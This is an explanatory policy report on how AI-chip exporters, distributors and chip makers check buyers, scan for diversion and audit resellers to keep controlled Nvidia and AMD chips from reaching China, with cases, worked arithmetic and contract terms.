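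New companies are a particular problem. Tom's Hardware's *Sanctioned China firms creating front companies to acquire AI chips, says report* gives the example of Sugon, a sanctioned Chinese company that formed another firm, Nettrix, to acquire Nvidia chips. A 2025 BIS rule automatically extended the restrictions on listed companies to firms they owned by 50 percent or more, but BIS suspended it that November for a year. JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* explains that during the suspension the restrictions generally applied only to the listed company itself, though BIS still cautioned exporters to assess red flags when dealing with an unlisted subsidiary.

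BIS states that, to comply with the November 2026 rule's new control on data centres, chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on direct or indirect ownership or control from China. Ownership tracing, which BIS only recommended in May 2025, is therefore becoming part of the legal minimum, although the licence requirement itself still depends on what the seller knows.

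### Where will the chips be?

A buyer can have one address for invoices, another for deliveries and a third where the servers will run. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia billed customers in Singapore for $23.7 billion, or 18 percent of its revenue, but shipments to Singapore came to less than 2 percent, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026). Grunewald and Fist had treated the 18 percent as exports to Singapore, and as a sign that a reasonable share of the chips was meant for China. The shipping figure weakens that argument, although it does not show where the chips went.

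For this reason, the address that matters most is the place of installation. BIS treats an unknown one as a red flag, and lists several other warning signs about addresses:

- The customer gives a home address, and no other site, for more chips than one person could use.
- The goods are going to a mail centre, freight forwarder, bank or similar business with no apparent need for large numbers of AI chips.
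- The end user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company, with no premises of its own.
- The customer shares an address with a party on the Consolidated Screening List, or has a very similar one.
- The purchaser's address is in a country that requires a licence.

Screening addresses as well as names can catch a new shell company that a sanctioned firm runs from its existing office. It also produces false alarms, because thousands of unrelated companies may share the address of one registration agent.

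The standard address check is to look up the address on a map and perhaps ask for a copy of the lease. A stronger check is to call the landlord on a phone number the seller has found itself. This could have helped in the Company-1 case, where the conspirators allegedly supplied false leases. BIS recommends getting a written attestation from the data centre that the end user has permission to operate there. A site visit can then confirm this.

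In the $120 million case, the broker had rented space in a Malaysian data centre, so the operator would have confirmed the tenancy. The seller would also have needed to ask how long the lease ran and how much electricity it included. A three-month lease for $120 million worth of servers would be a reason to question the buyer. If the buyer owns the data centre, there is no landlord to ask, so the seller has to check with the land registry or the electricity company, or visit the site.

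### Could the site run the order?

BIS also lists as a red flag a data centre that does not or cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space for the chips. A seller can test such a confirmation with some arithmetic. Nvidia rates its own eight-chip H100 server, the DGX H100, at about 10.2 kilowatts (kW) at full load. For an order of 2,400 H100s:

- 2,400 chips ÷ 8 chips per server = 300 servers
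- 300 servers × 10.2 kW = 3,060 kW, or about 3 megawatts (MW)

Cooling comes on top of this. If cooling and other overheads add 30 percent, the site needs about 4 MW.

The seller can compare these figures with the site's contracted power, minus what other tenants use. If the data centre has 1.5 MW available for new servers, it could run about 147 of the 300, and the buyer has to explain where the others are going. The buyer may have a good explanation, such as a second site or an expansion due in six months. The seller should get the contract figure from the electricity company or the data centre's operator, because a buyer can alter a power contract as easily as a lease.

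Power per rack can also reveal a mismatch. A hall that supplies 12 kW to each rack can power only one of these servers per rack, so the order would need 300 racks. A buyer that has rented 40 racks could run only 40 of the 300 servers.

BIS separately advises sellers to find out whether a data centre can run more than 10 MW of AI servers, enough power for about 980 of the servers above, or 7,800 H100s. It wants extra scrutiny of these sites because Chinese companies might use them to train AI models remotely. The threshold is a poor guide to smuggling risk, since the order in the $120 million case needed less than a third of that power.

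The capacity check works best against buyers who never meant to switch the servers on. A smuggler can pass it by renting enough real capacity, but that costs money and involves a data centre operator who may notice when the servers leave.

### What will the buyer do with the chips, and can it pay for them?

On a typical form, the buyer picks from a short list of uses. BIS suggests asking whether the customer will use the chips itself, hold them in stock, resell them to a named customer or rent them out as a cloud service. The seller's engineers can also talk to the buyer's engineers about networking, cooling and maintenance. A company about to run 300 servers should have someone who can discuss these, whereas a front company may not. If the buyer is acting for another company, the seller should contact that company directly, as Nvidia did in Thailand.

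Sellers need to ask cloud companies different questions, because customers in China can use a cloud company's servers over the internet without the servers being moved. Since May 2025, BIS has treated it as a red flag when a cloud provider does not affirm that its users are not headquartered in China, although renting to such users was generally legal. The November 2026 rule restricts these rentals. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies headquartered in China or another country the rule covers. An H100 rates about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that work as one over a network count together. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online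 shops use to suggest products.

The order should also fit the buyer's finances. If a company orders 2,400 H100s for $120 million and its filed accounts show annual revenue of $2 million, someone else must be paying. Young cloud companies often borrow to buy chips, so this can be innocent, but a real loan has a lender who can confirm it. The seller can also ask how the buyer expects to earn the money back. If every chip were rented out all year at $2 an hour, the buyer would take in about $42 million before paying for electricity and interest, so it would need nearly three years to cover the purchase. A genuine cloud company will have done this calculation and may have customer contracts to support it. The seller should also check the source of any deposit, such as the one Tommy Shad English allegedly paid on the failed Thai order.

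### What an end-use certificate adds

The end-use certificate collects the buyer's answers in a signed statement. BIS published a model certificate in 2023 to stop Western electronics from reaching Russia. Reed Smith's *New BIS Best Practice For Preventing Diversion To Russia* (2023) lists its contents as the customer's details and role in the sale, the intended use, the end user's name and address, the goods, and a promise to obey the EAR and pass the same terms on to later buyers. For AI chips, BIS's 2025 version adds the delivery and installation addresses, and the headquarters of the customer, the end user and their parent companies. BIS also asks cloud providers to attest that they will not give Chinese companies access to the chips to train AI models.

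A certificate's main value is that it commits a named person to specific claims. It does not verify those claims, but the seller can check them, and prosecutors can use them later if they prove false. A vague certificate ("for use in data centres in Asia") is therefore much less useful than one that gives a building, a number of servers and an installation date.

In the weakest version of this check, a broker emails the seller a signed PDF of the certificate. A careful seller sends the certificate directly to the named end user, checks the registry to confirm that the signer is a director or has a director's authority, and calls the end user back on a number found independently. These steps catch forged signatures, but not a customer that is taking part in the scheme, as Company-1 allegedly was.

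### Asking riskier buyers to prove more

Few sellers could do all of this for every order. Under tiered certification, the seller sorts buyers by risk and asks the riskier ones for more evidence. A seller's tiers might look like this:

| Buyer | What the seller requires |
|---|---|
| Established customer adding servers at a known site | A signed certificate and confirmation of the installation address |
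| New customer with clear owners and a plausible order | Also the registry file, confirmation from the landlord and a capacity check |
| Reseller, buyer with unclear owners, or buyer whose order far exceeds its revenue | Also audited accounts, the lender's confirmation, the end user's own certificate, a site visit and approval from someone outside the sales team |

US policy already contains versions of this idea. The Biden-era worldwide rule, now formally rescinded, would have let buyers in many countries obtain up to 1,700 advanced chips under an exception. Companies seeking a broader national authorization had to be able to verify that their chips had not left the intended country, according to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that recipients of the chips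 BIS may now license for sale to China in effect have to show the US government that they have a satisfactory compliance framework. The China rule's conditions include customer screening and KYC procedures, and Morrison Foerster sees them as a guide to what the government may want from future exports.

Tiers can also simplify the process for buyers that have proved trustworthy. Mayer Brown suggests that the Validated End User programme, under which BIS approves trusted data centre operators in advance, could offer a clearer way to meet many of the due diligence requirements.

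The weak point of tiered checks is that a smuggler can stay below the threshold by splitting an order among several companies. If light checks apply below 1,700 chips, for example, each company can order 1,500. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* identified the small-order exception, which covered much smaller quantities, as one of the few loopholes left in the Biden-era rule. A seller can make splitting harder by adding up orders that share an owner, address or source of payment, and applying the stricter checks once the total passes the threshold.

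### The burden on honest buyers

Stricter checks could hurt small buyers most. If a site visit costs $10,000, it adds less than 0.01 percent to a $120 million order but 4 percent to the price of a single $250,000 server. Delay is probably worse, because a start-up that waits two months for its only servers may have nothing to sell in the meantime. Tom's Hardware argues that tracking products to their end users would be too expensive for any company and might drive legitimate customers away.

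Grunewald and Fist respond that chip exporters would bear most of the cost and can afford it. They put Nvidia's net income for its 2024 financial year at $30 billion, and note that US demand is strong enough for the company to redirect chips from risky Asian buyers to American ones. This is a good answer to worries about Nvidia's profits, but an honest Malaysian start-up would still lose its chips to an American buyer. Resellers with thin margins also can't absorb the cost as easily as Nvidia can. Powers (2026) observes in *Mind the Gap* that the Commerce Department is stressing enforcement while engaging less with industry, which may leave smaller sellers unsure how much checking is enough.

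Running the quick checks on every buyer makes more sense than exempting small orders altogether. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one server. A registry search and a comparison of website versions take perhaps an hour and would expose the least careful smugglers.

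Stronger checks also require buyers to reveal more. Owners may have to hand over identity documents, and a cloud company may have to disclose its customer list, which it would be reluctant to show a supplier that has its own cloud business. An independent auditor can reduce this problem by examining the list and reporting only whether it contains companies headquartered in China. Landlords and electricity companies will usually need the buyer's permission to discuss an account, so the seller should request a signed consent along with the certificate. A refusal to answer can be a red flag, but a buyer that offers an audit instead of its full customer list is behaving reasonably.

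The risk of discrimination is harder to remove. The ownership test depends on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters, not on anyone's ethnicity or citizenship, so a Singaporean company with a Chinese-born founder does not count as Chinese. But a nervous salesperson may treat a Chinese surname as a warning sign and stop returning calls. That would be unfair, and it would also be ineffective because it would miss people like English, the American who allegedly fronted the Thai orders. Sellers can limit the problem by writing down their criteria, applying them to domestic and foreign buyers alike, and recording the reason for each refusal. They can do less about unequal treatment in the rules themselves, such as the November 2026 exemption for companies headquartered in the United States.

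Some buyers will pass every check honestly and divert the chips later. Grunewald and Fist's smuggling estimate includes smugglers who set up real cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia, order large numbers of chips directly from server makers or chip makers, and re-export a portion. Such a company has premises, electricity, staff and paying customers, and its certificate may even be true when signed. Before shipping, a seller can at least make the buyer agree to later inspections. It can also split a large order into batches and hold back the second if servers from the first go missing.

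## What can automated scans for smuggling find?

Sellers make most of their checks on a buyer once, before shipping, so they can miss a buyer that starts diverting chips a year later. Automated scans can continue after the sale. The SIA counts scanning for smuggling as a compliance-plus measure. Companies and researchers do it in three ways: they search online marketplaces for chips that should not be on sale, screen existing customers again as new information arrives, and check order and trade records for odd patterns. A person then has to investigate the leads these scans produce.

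### Searching marketplaces for chips on sale

A marketplace search takes a list of product names and websites and produces a list of advertisements, ideally with the seller's name, the quantity and photographs. Grunewald and Fist ran automated searches for Nvidia's H100 and H200 on Baidu Tieba, a Chinese forum that often serves as an informal marketplace, and on the Chinese shopping sites JD.com and Taobao. They checked by hand whether the seller in each result claimed to have controlled chips. This left 132 listings, 57 for servers and 75 for individual cards.

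Some sellers on Baidu Tieba also stated how much stock they had. Server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and card listings about 400, and Grunewald and Fist put the total implied stock at around 100,000 H100s as of December 2024. Applying the averages to all 132 listings gives roughly that figure (57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400). But many listings gave no quantity, sellers have a reason to exaggerate, and two brokers may advertise the same servers. The total would also be about 70 percent of the chips that Grunewald and Fist think smugglers moved in all of 2024, which seems a lot to be unsold at once. They treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists.

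Some of the advertisements are probably fake. Grunewald and Fist note that *Wall Street Journal* reporters identified about 70 sellers in 2024 and could verify 25 of them. The largest deals may never appear online, because a buyer who wants thousands of chips can get a better price by negotiating directly with a supplier.

An advertisement is most useful to a chip company if the company can trace the goods to a customer. The SIA describes companies asking retailers to remove unauthorised listings and tracing where the goods came from. Removing a listing does little, since the seller can post it again. To trace the goods, the company needs a serial number, from a photograph or by buying one of the machines, to look up in its shipping records. Nvidia's records might identify only the server maker, which may have sold to a distributor that sold to a reseller. The trace therefore works only if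 each company kept the number and is willing to share it.

Tracing a chip through its maker can be slow. When investigators asked the US chip designer AMD about its chips in Russian weapons, it could sometimes name the distributor and the intended end user, but each reply took three to four months, according to staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. More than two-thirds of Intel's replies took six months or longer.

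Smugglers can also break the link. In the Super Micro case, they allegedly transferred the real servers' serial numbers to the dummies (Tom's Hardware). A company that later found one of the real servers on sale in China would have had no valid number on the case to look up. The chips inside have their own serial numbers, but reading them usually requires physical access to the server. Chinese retailers also advertise banned Nvidia chips in servers built by Chinese companies, which suggests that smugglers bring in some chips separately. The serial number on one of those servers would identify its Chinese manufacturer, not who diverted the chips.

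### Screening customers again

In repeated screening, the seller supplies its customers' names, addresses, directors and owners. Software compares them with the latest sanctions lists, company registries, ownership databases and lists of high-risk addresses, and reports possible matches. The seller has to repeat this because a customer's status can change after the sale. When Megaspeed went onto the Entity List in November 2026, a seller that rescreened its customers every night would have known by the next day. It could then have stopped any new orders, spare parts and software that needed a licence, but Megaspeed already had billions of dollars' worth of hardware.

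A rule change can affect a customer that has not changed. After the May 2026 BIS guidance on Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, a seller that had cleared a Malaysian buyer in 2025 had to recheck where the buyer's parent company was based.

Software that compares only names is easy to defeat. After the United States blacklisted the Chinese server maker Inspur in 2023, Inspur renamed its US subsidiary Aivres, which continued to acquire and export Nvidia chips. This account comes from OECD's *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports. The two names are not similar, but an ownership database would connect them. The match would have given a seller a reason to investigate Aivres, though it would not necessarily have made the sale illegal.

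The best evidence of what wider screening can find comes from the effort to keep chips out of Russia. In early 2024 BIS gave customs data to AMD, Intel, Analog Devices and Texas Instruments and asked them to compare it with their distribution records. All four found companies in their supply chains that posed a risk of diversion. AMD then ran a special report in its risk-analysis software and found 11 more. Staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations noted that the companies could have obtained similar data earlier from commercial sources or researchers in Kyiv. Texas Instruments initially screened customers only against government lists and its own list of names to avoid. It used risk-analysis software only after a possible match, if at all.

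The staff say the 11 companies AMD identified "may be" diverting its products, so some could be false alarms. But AMD found them by making fuller use of a commercial tool, which suggests that some sellers could improve their screening quickly and at little cost.

### Looking for odd orders and shipments

Anomaly detection means searching records for customers, routes or quantities that do not fit the usual pattern. A seller can search its own orders, its distributors' sales and stock reports, and customs records, which are commercially available for some countries. The result is a list of transactions that need an explanation. Analog Devices has a team that looks for red flags in sales, order backlogs and inventories, and the company told Senate staff that the team blocked $66 million of sales in its 2023 financial year. That figure does not show how many of the blocked buyers were diverting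 chips.

Sudden growth is the simplest pattern to look for. The Senate staff added up exports by the same four chip makers and found that shipments to Kazakhstan in 2023 were more than 550 times their 2021 level, while those to Armenia were nearly 12 times as high. Almost any software would flag those increases. But a scan for growth would have missed mainland China and Hong Kong, which researchers repeatedly identified as Russia's two largest continuing sources of chips, because exports there fell over the same period.

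Growth is even less useful for AI chips because demand is rising so fast. Malaysia imported $3.4 billion of AI chips and other processors from Taiwan in March and April 2025, more than in all of 2024, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*. Companies were rushing to fill new data centres in the region, so much of the increase may have been legitimate.

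Comparing two figures that should agree is often more revealing. Megaspeed's hardware imports, for example, exceeded its declared data centre capacity (Tom's Hardware). Its supplier's own accounts also showed how large a customer it was. A letter from the Office of Senator Tom Cotton cites a report that Megaspeed's purchases made up nearly 2 percent of a US chip company's worldwide data centre sales in one year. The same report described near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore, which someone could only have discovered by visiting.

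Some shipments stand out because the exporter's usual business has nothing to do with servers. Bloomberg found in trade data that a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai had reportedly sold Russian companies more than 1,000 Dell servers containing H100s between April and August 2024 (GZERO Media). A rule that flags drug companies exporting AI servers would catch this case and cause few false alarms. Export data can also reveal smaller deals. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an investigative group, used it to identify six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060 in total, bound for two Chinese companies.

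However, customs data contains only what the shipper declares. Chinese chip sellers have told reporters that they relabel shipments as tea or toys, and a search for Nvidia servers won't find those shipments.

### What C4ADS found in public records

C4ADS has combined several of these methods. In 2024, it and *The New York Times* searched more than 100,000 Chinese procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted Nvidia chips. Trade records also showed a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers containing such chips from Taiwan and had sent similar hardware to Beijing.

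For its September 2026 report, C4ADS brought together Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records. It described three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach users in China:

- **University purchases.** Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026.
- **Shipment through other countries.** This pathway covers the 50 shipments mentioned earlier, worth about $13.4 million in total.
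- **Opaque ownership.** The example is Megaspeed, with its $4.6 billion of Nvidia imports.

These figures measure different things. C4ADS did not show how much of Megaspeed's hardware, if any, went to China. The other two pathways total about $15 million, enough for perhaps a few hundred chips, whereas Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem because it had only about six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents named.

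The procurement records are also hard to search. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) says the chips often appear in large orders for many products, so software has to read the item lists as well as the titles. Regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products often handle the sales. Officials sometimes conceal the buyer's name. The Wire China says this generally indicates a sensitive, state-controlled organisation, so the most important buyers may be the hardest to identify.

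A purchase record does not prove that anyone smuggled the chips. One of the contracts was for four A100s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2022, so these might be old stock. In a more recent case, a Reuters review of 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 found that Northwestern Polytechnical University, on the Entity List since 2001, bought two H200s in October 2026 from a little-known Chinese supplier (AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026)). The United States had begun to allow some H200 exports to China that January, though not to blacklisted institutions. The supplier may have bought smuggled chips, or chips that entered China legally but should not have gone to this university. The records contain little about where the chips came from, and without a serial number Nvidia can't match them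 to a sale.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate scan produces many false alarms when diversion is rare. Suppose a seller handles 10,000 orders, of which buyers divert 100. Its software flags 80 percent of the diverted orders and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others:

- 80% of 100 diverted orders = 80 correct flags
- 5% of 9,900 honest orders = 495 false flags
- 80 correct flags ÷ 575 flags in total = 14%

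About six out of seven flags therefore concern honest buyers, and the software misses 20 diverted orders. The scan is still useful, because an investigator is 14 times as likely to find diversion in a flagged order as in one picked at random.

The seller now has to investigate 575 orders. If each takes two working days, that is 1,150 days of work, or about five people for a year. They will spend 990 of those days on honest customers. A team of two could investigate only about 230 flagged orders in a year and would come across about 32 of the diverted ones. The seller can't ignore the rest, because some will have red flags that it has a duty to resolve. Refusing every flagged order would save time and stop the 80 diverted orders, but it would also turn away 495 honest buyers.

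A second check can narrow the list. The seller might call the named end user or ask the electricity company about the site's capacity. The table shows the effect of a second check that is as accurate as the first and whose errors are unrelated to the first's. It also shows the effects of two other changes to the example.

| Situation | Orders flagged | Correct flags | Share correct | Diverted orders missed |
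|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 575 | 80 | 14% | 20 |
| Buyers divert only 10 orders | About 508 | 8 | 1.6% | 2 |
| Software wrongly flags 1% of honest orders | 179 | 80 | 45% | 20 |
| Second check on the 575 flagged orders | About 89 | 64 | 72% | 36 |

The second check makes the remaining flags much more reliable, but it also clears 16 diverted orders that the software had flagged. In practice, both checks will often be wrong about the same customers. An honest new cloud company may look suspicious in both because it has a virtual office and no website. A smuggler with a real office and a cooperative director may pass both. The second check should therefore use different information from the first.

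Nobody outside the companies can replace these invented numbers with real ones. The SIA gives no error rates for its members' software, and no AI chip seller appears to have published any for its own scans. A seller could estimate the share of correct flags by recording how each investigation ended, although it can't see what a refused buyer would have done with the chips. Measuring missed diversion is harder, because the seller has to learn about orders that its software never flagged. It could run the software on old orders that investigators later linked to smuggling, using only the information available at the time of sale. This test would probably overstate how much smuggling the software catches, since the smugglers who were caught may have been easier to detect.

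## How can chip makers limit resale and audit their distributors?

Once a chip maker sells its chips, it usually relies on other companies to know where they are. Nvidia checks the server maker, the server maker checks its distributor, the distributor checks the reseller, and the reseller checks whoever places the order. Each company can do its check properly without Nvidia learning who runs the servers. In 2024, AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments each told staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that their direct customers were not the main source of diverted chips. The staff pointed out that the chips must be coming from their customers' customers, about whom the companies knew much less.

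A chip maker can try to keep some control over its chips through contract terms that limit what buyers may do with them. It can also audit its distributors, but it generally needs a contractual right to do so.

### Who can enforce a resale ban?

A resale ban forbids the buyer from selling, leasing or moving the chips without the seller's consent. This suits an end user such as a neocloud, a smaller cloud company that rents out AI chips. A distributor's business is resale, so its contract instead has to limit which customers or countries it may sell to. A flow-down term requires the distributor to include the same restrictions in its own sales contracts.

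Normally, only the parties to a contract can enforce it. Suppose Nvidia sells chips to a server maker, whose servers pass through a distributor to a reseller in Kuala Lumpur. If the reseller sends them to Shenzhen, it breaks its contract with the distributor, but it has no contract with Nvidia. Nvidia can complain to the server maker, which can complain to the distributor, which must decide whether to sue a customer it may want to keep. Some jurisdictions, including England and Singapore, let a contract give an outsider the right to enforce it, so a well-drafted flow-down term (one that each seller must include in its contract with the next buyer) would give the chip maker that right.

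| Term | Who can enforce it, and against whom | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No resale or relocation without consent | The seller, against its direct buyer | The seller first has to find out that the chips have moved |
| Flow-down of the same terms | The seller, against a buyer that leaves them out; each buyer, against the next | One company that omits the terms breaks the chain |
| Right to audit | The seller, against its direct buyer, or further down if later contracts name it | The seller may never use it |
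| Financial penalty | The seller, through a court or arbitrator | A shell company may have nothing to pay with |
| End of supply or support | The seller, without going to court | The buyer may not need either again |

If a buyer breaks an agreement not to resell chips, the chip maker can only sue for breach of contract, not patent infringement. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the US Supreme Court held that a company cannot use its patents to control a product after selling it, even if the buyer agreed to restrictions.

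### What companies' published terms contain

Chip makers generally keep their contracts with large customers confidential, but several companies in the supply chain publish standard terms. NVIDIA's *Terms of Sale* (2025) for its online store require customers to buy for their own personal or business use, "but not for resale", and allow Nvidia to cancel an order that breaches the terms. Ownership passes to the customer on delivery, so Nvidia could then sue but could not simply take the hardware back. These terms also cover only a small part of the problem, because data-centre servers mostly reach their users through server makers and distributors.

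AMD's *Legal information* (2025), part of the documentation for its Instinct AI chips, bars customers from reselling or transferring products to prohibited people or countries without government authorization. A flow-down term requires them to impose "terms at least as restrictive" on their own customers. AMD also bans re-export to Russia and Belarus, even if the law would allow it. It has no equivalent ban for China, where it can legally sell some products, so whether a customer broke the contract by sending a chip there depends on whether that chip needed a licence. A clause that listed the controlled chips and required AMD's consent for every resale would be easier to apply.

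Distributors' terms seem designed largely to pass on responsibility. TD SYNNEX, a large technology distributor, tells buyers that some suppliers require it to pass terms on to resellers and end users, and that buyers accept these terms by buying. The terms are on a separate web page, so a small reseller could accept them without reading them. In Ingram Micro's *Trade Compliance Information Sheet* (2021) for Qatar, the buyer acknowledges the restrictions on resale and agrees to indemnify the distributor. Buyers who sign Tech Data's *Statement of Assurance* accept responsibility for obtaining any export licence. These provisions may protect the distributor in a dispute, but they do not give the chip maker the name of the next customer.

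Support contracts can also discourage resale. NVIDIA's *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023), which covers the company's own brand of AI servers, ends support when the owner transfers a machine to someone else. Buyers of systems with more than four chips must also buy installation, which involves a site survey. However, only customers with four-hour replacement service must tell NVIDIA when they move a machine. Extending that duty to all customers would cost little, and NVIDIA could then investigate when someone requests a spare part from an unfamiliar address.

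Losing support is less of a threat in China, where a sizeable trade repairs banned chips. GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) describes independent shops that salvage components from dead graphics cards and modify them by hand. Software licences are similarly limited, because although NVIDIA (2026) makes its enterprise software licence non-transferable, much of the basic software for its chips is free to download.

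### The EU's "no re-export to Russia" clause

BIS encourages sellers to have their terms passed on to later buyers, but the European Union has made a resale clause compulsory for some goods. Article 12g of its main regulation on Russia sanctions, added in December 2023, requires exporters to ban re-export to Russia in their contracts with buyers. The rule took effect in March 2024 and covers firearms, aviation goods and a list of items that Russia needs for its weapons, including many kinds of chips. Sales to close partners such as the United States and Japan are exempt. The contract must include adequate remedies for a breach, and an exporter that learns of one must inform its national authority.

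Contracts can become much more detailed when the law requires a clause, as two Taiwanese server makers' terms show. The ordinary export clause in ASUS's *Appendix Export Control and Sanctions Compliance* has only two sentences, which require distributors to obey export laws and keep the products away from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The clause required by EU law also makes distributors monitor resellers, report problems immediately and supply information on request. A breach can cost them up to 10 percent of the contract's value or the price of the goods, whichever is higher. Gigabyte's *Export Control Policy* has almost identical wording, probably because the European Commission published a model clause, but it sets the penalty at 30 percent and allows two weeks for supplying information.

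ASUS also publishes an end-use certificate with detailed promises about resale, but it excludes products classified under 3A090 and 4A090, the categories for the most advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. The company may use a separate form for those products.

It is unclear how much diversion the EU clause has prevented. No public study appears to have separated its effect from the effect of other sanctions the EU adopted around the same time, and the server makers' terms don't show whether anyone has paid a penalty. The clause probably helps most with honest distributors that would otherwise be careless, since it gives them a specific duty to watch their resellers.

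The penalties look small compared with the profits from smuggling AI chips. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, put the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips at $2.8 million. Suppose a smuggler bought one through legal channels for $1.5 million:

- Profit before costs: $2.8 million − $1.5 million = $1.3 million
- Penalty at 10 percent of the purchase price: $150,000
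- Penalty at 30 percent: $450,000

A smuggler who was certain to pay the higher penalty would still make $850,000. If the seller caught and collected from only one smuggler in four, the penalty would have to be $5.2 million per rack to cancel out the expected profit. A court might refuse to enforce a penalty that large. Singapore's courts, for example, do not enforce penalties that far exceed a genuine estimate of the seller's loss.

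A shell company may have no money, and its owners can close it and register another. A seller is better protected if it gets security before delivery, such as a bank guarantee or a promise from a parent company with real assets.

Losing access to future chips is a much bigger threat to an established distributor or neocloud than to a shell company set up for a single order, which therefore lacks this reason to cooperate. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that an executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, said his company would adopt Nvidia's monitoring tool if that helped it get approval for chips.

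### How to audit a distributor's sales

A sales-data audit checks whether a distributor can account for everything it received. According to the SIA, chip companies examine distributors' customers, locations, stock and items sold. Much of this information comes from point-of-sale data, the distributor's record of what it sold and to whom.

An audit of a distributor that handles AI servers might go like this:

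1. The auditor gets the number of servers delivered, and their serial numbers, from the server maker's shipping records, so that the distributor cannot understate what it received.
2. The auditor adds the stock at the start of the year, then subtracts reported sales and returns. The result is the stock that should remain.
3. Someone counts the servers in the warehouse and compares their serial numbers with the list.
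4. The auditor matches each reported sale to an invoice, a delivery record and a payment, and asks the customer to confirm what it received.

The first three steps might produce these figures:

| | Servers |
|---|---|
| Stock at the start of the year | 40 |
| Received during the year | +500 |
| Reported sales to named customers | −430 |
| Returned to the server maker | −10 |
| Stock that should remain | 100 |
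| Stock counted in the warehouse | 76 |
| Unaccounted for | 24 |

At eight chips per server, 192 chips are missing. There may be an innocent explanation, such as servers that are on loan for demonstrations or that the distributor has delivered but not yet recorded as sold. The distributor should have a document for each server.

The arithmetic does not show whether the 430 reported sales were genuine. Suppose the distributor recorded 120 servers as sold to a Malaysian cloud company, but the company confirms receiving only 80. The other 40 went elsewhere under that company's name, and the totals still balance. The auditor can discover this only by contacting the customer, and will not discover it if the customer is part of the scheme. If another 60 servers went to a reseller, the auditor also needs the reseller's records to locate them.

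Auditors often check a sample to save time, which makes small-scale diversion easy to miss. If an auditor traces 20 of the 430 servers at random, the sample has about a 14 percent chance of missing all 40 diverted ones. If only five were diverted, that chance rises to about 79 percent. AI servers can cost several hundred thousand dollars each, so an auditor can reasonably trace all 430, though sampling is unavoidable for cheap chips that distributors ship by the million.

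*When Partners Become a Compliance Liability*, by the consultancy Channelnomics, describes another record, deal registration, in which a distributor or reseller names the intended customer. A chip maker can compare that name with the one in the later sales data. If an order registered for a university ends up with an unknown trading company, the distributor has to explain why.

### How to audit a distributor's procedures

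An on-site audit of procedures examines whether a distributor would notice a suspicious customer. The auditor reads the distributor's policies, interviews staff and follows a few past orders from the first enquiry to delivery. Even if every server is accounted for, the auditor might discover serious weaknesses, such as that nobody screens customers' addresses or that a sales manager can release an order the compliance team has put on hold.

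A distributor with an excellent compliance manual may still have servers missing, so a chip maker needs to audit both procedures and sales. It should also make some visits unannounced, because a distributor with a month's notice can tidy its files or borrow stock. Super Micro's audits allegedly failed because conspirators prepared dummy servers for them.

### What chip makers were doing in 2024

In October 2024 the SIA wrote that chip companies "regularly audit distributors' sales data". A month earlier, the Senate subcommittee's staff had found that two of the four large companies they examined did not routinely audit distributors' export controls, and that none audited every distributor's controls each year. The inquiry concerned Russia and did not include Nvidia, but the four companies, like Nvidia, sold through long chains of distributors.

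Texas Instruments had the contractual right to audit its distributors for compliance, but it did so only when a particular concern arose, and it had not audited any since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In July 2023, someone emailed the company about a customer of its largest distributor. The email named the products and the companies they were meant for, and included photographs of boxes said to be going to Russia. Texas Instruments investigated, and both it and the distributor blocked the customer, but Texas Instruments did not audit the distributor.

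It is reasonable to audit riskier distributors more often than others. But Texas Instruments had received a detailed warning about a sale through its biggest distributor, and that should have been enough to justify an audit. An audit could have shown whether the distributor had missed other customers like the one in that sale.

The company also had little information about some of its direct buyers. Its website let people buy chips without naming an end user. When BIS asked about one suspicious buyer, Texas Instruments could provide only the certifications required for online purchases, which were boxes buyers ticked to confirm that the chips were not for military use.

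Intel regularly audited its distributors, but mainly to check prices and other commercial terms. It told the staff in early May 2024 that not every audit covered export controls, and later that month said export compliance was one component of the auditor's review. AMD and Analog Devices covered export controls in all their distributor audits but did not visit every distributor each year. An AMD audit official described the audits as "scripted" and "not difficult", which the staff took as a sign that the company could do more of them.

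Analog Devices had made the largest changes. After the invasion it reviewed its entire compliance programme and stopped selling through brokers and third-party websites, which it concluded carried a high risk of diversion. Ending these sales is simpler than auditing hundreds of small brokers, but it can make buying harder for honest customers who rely on them.

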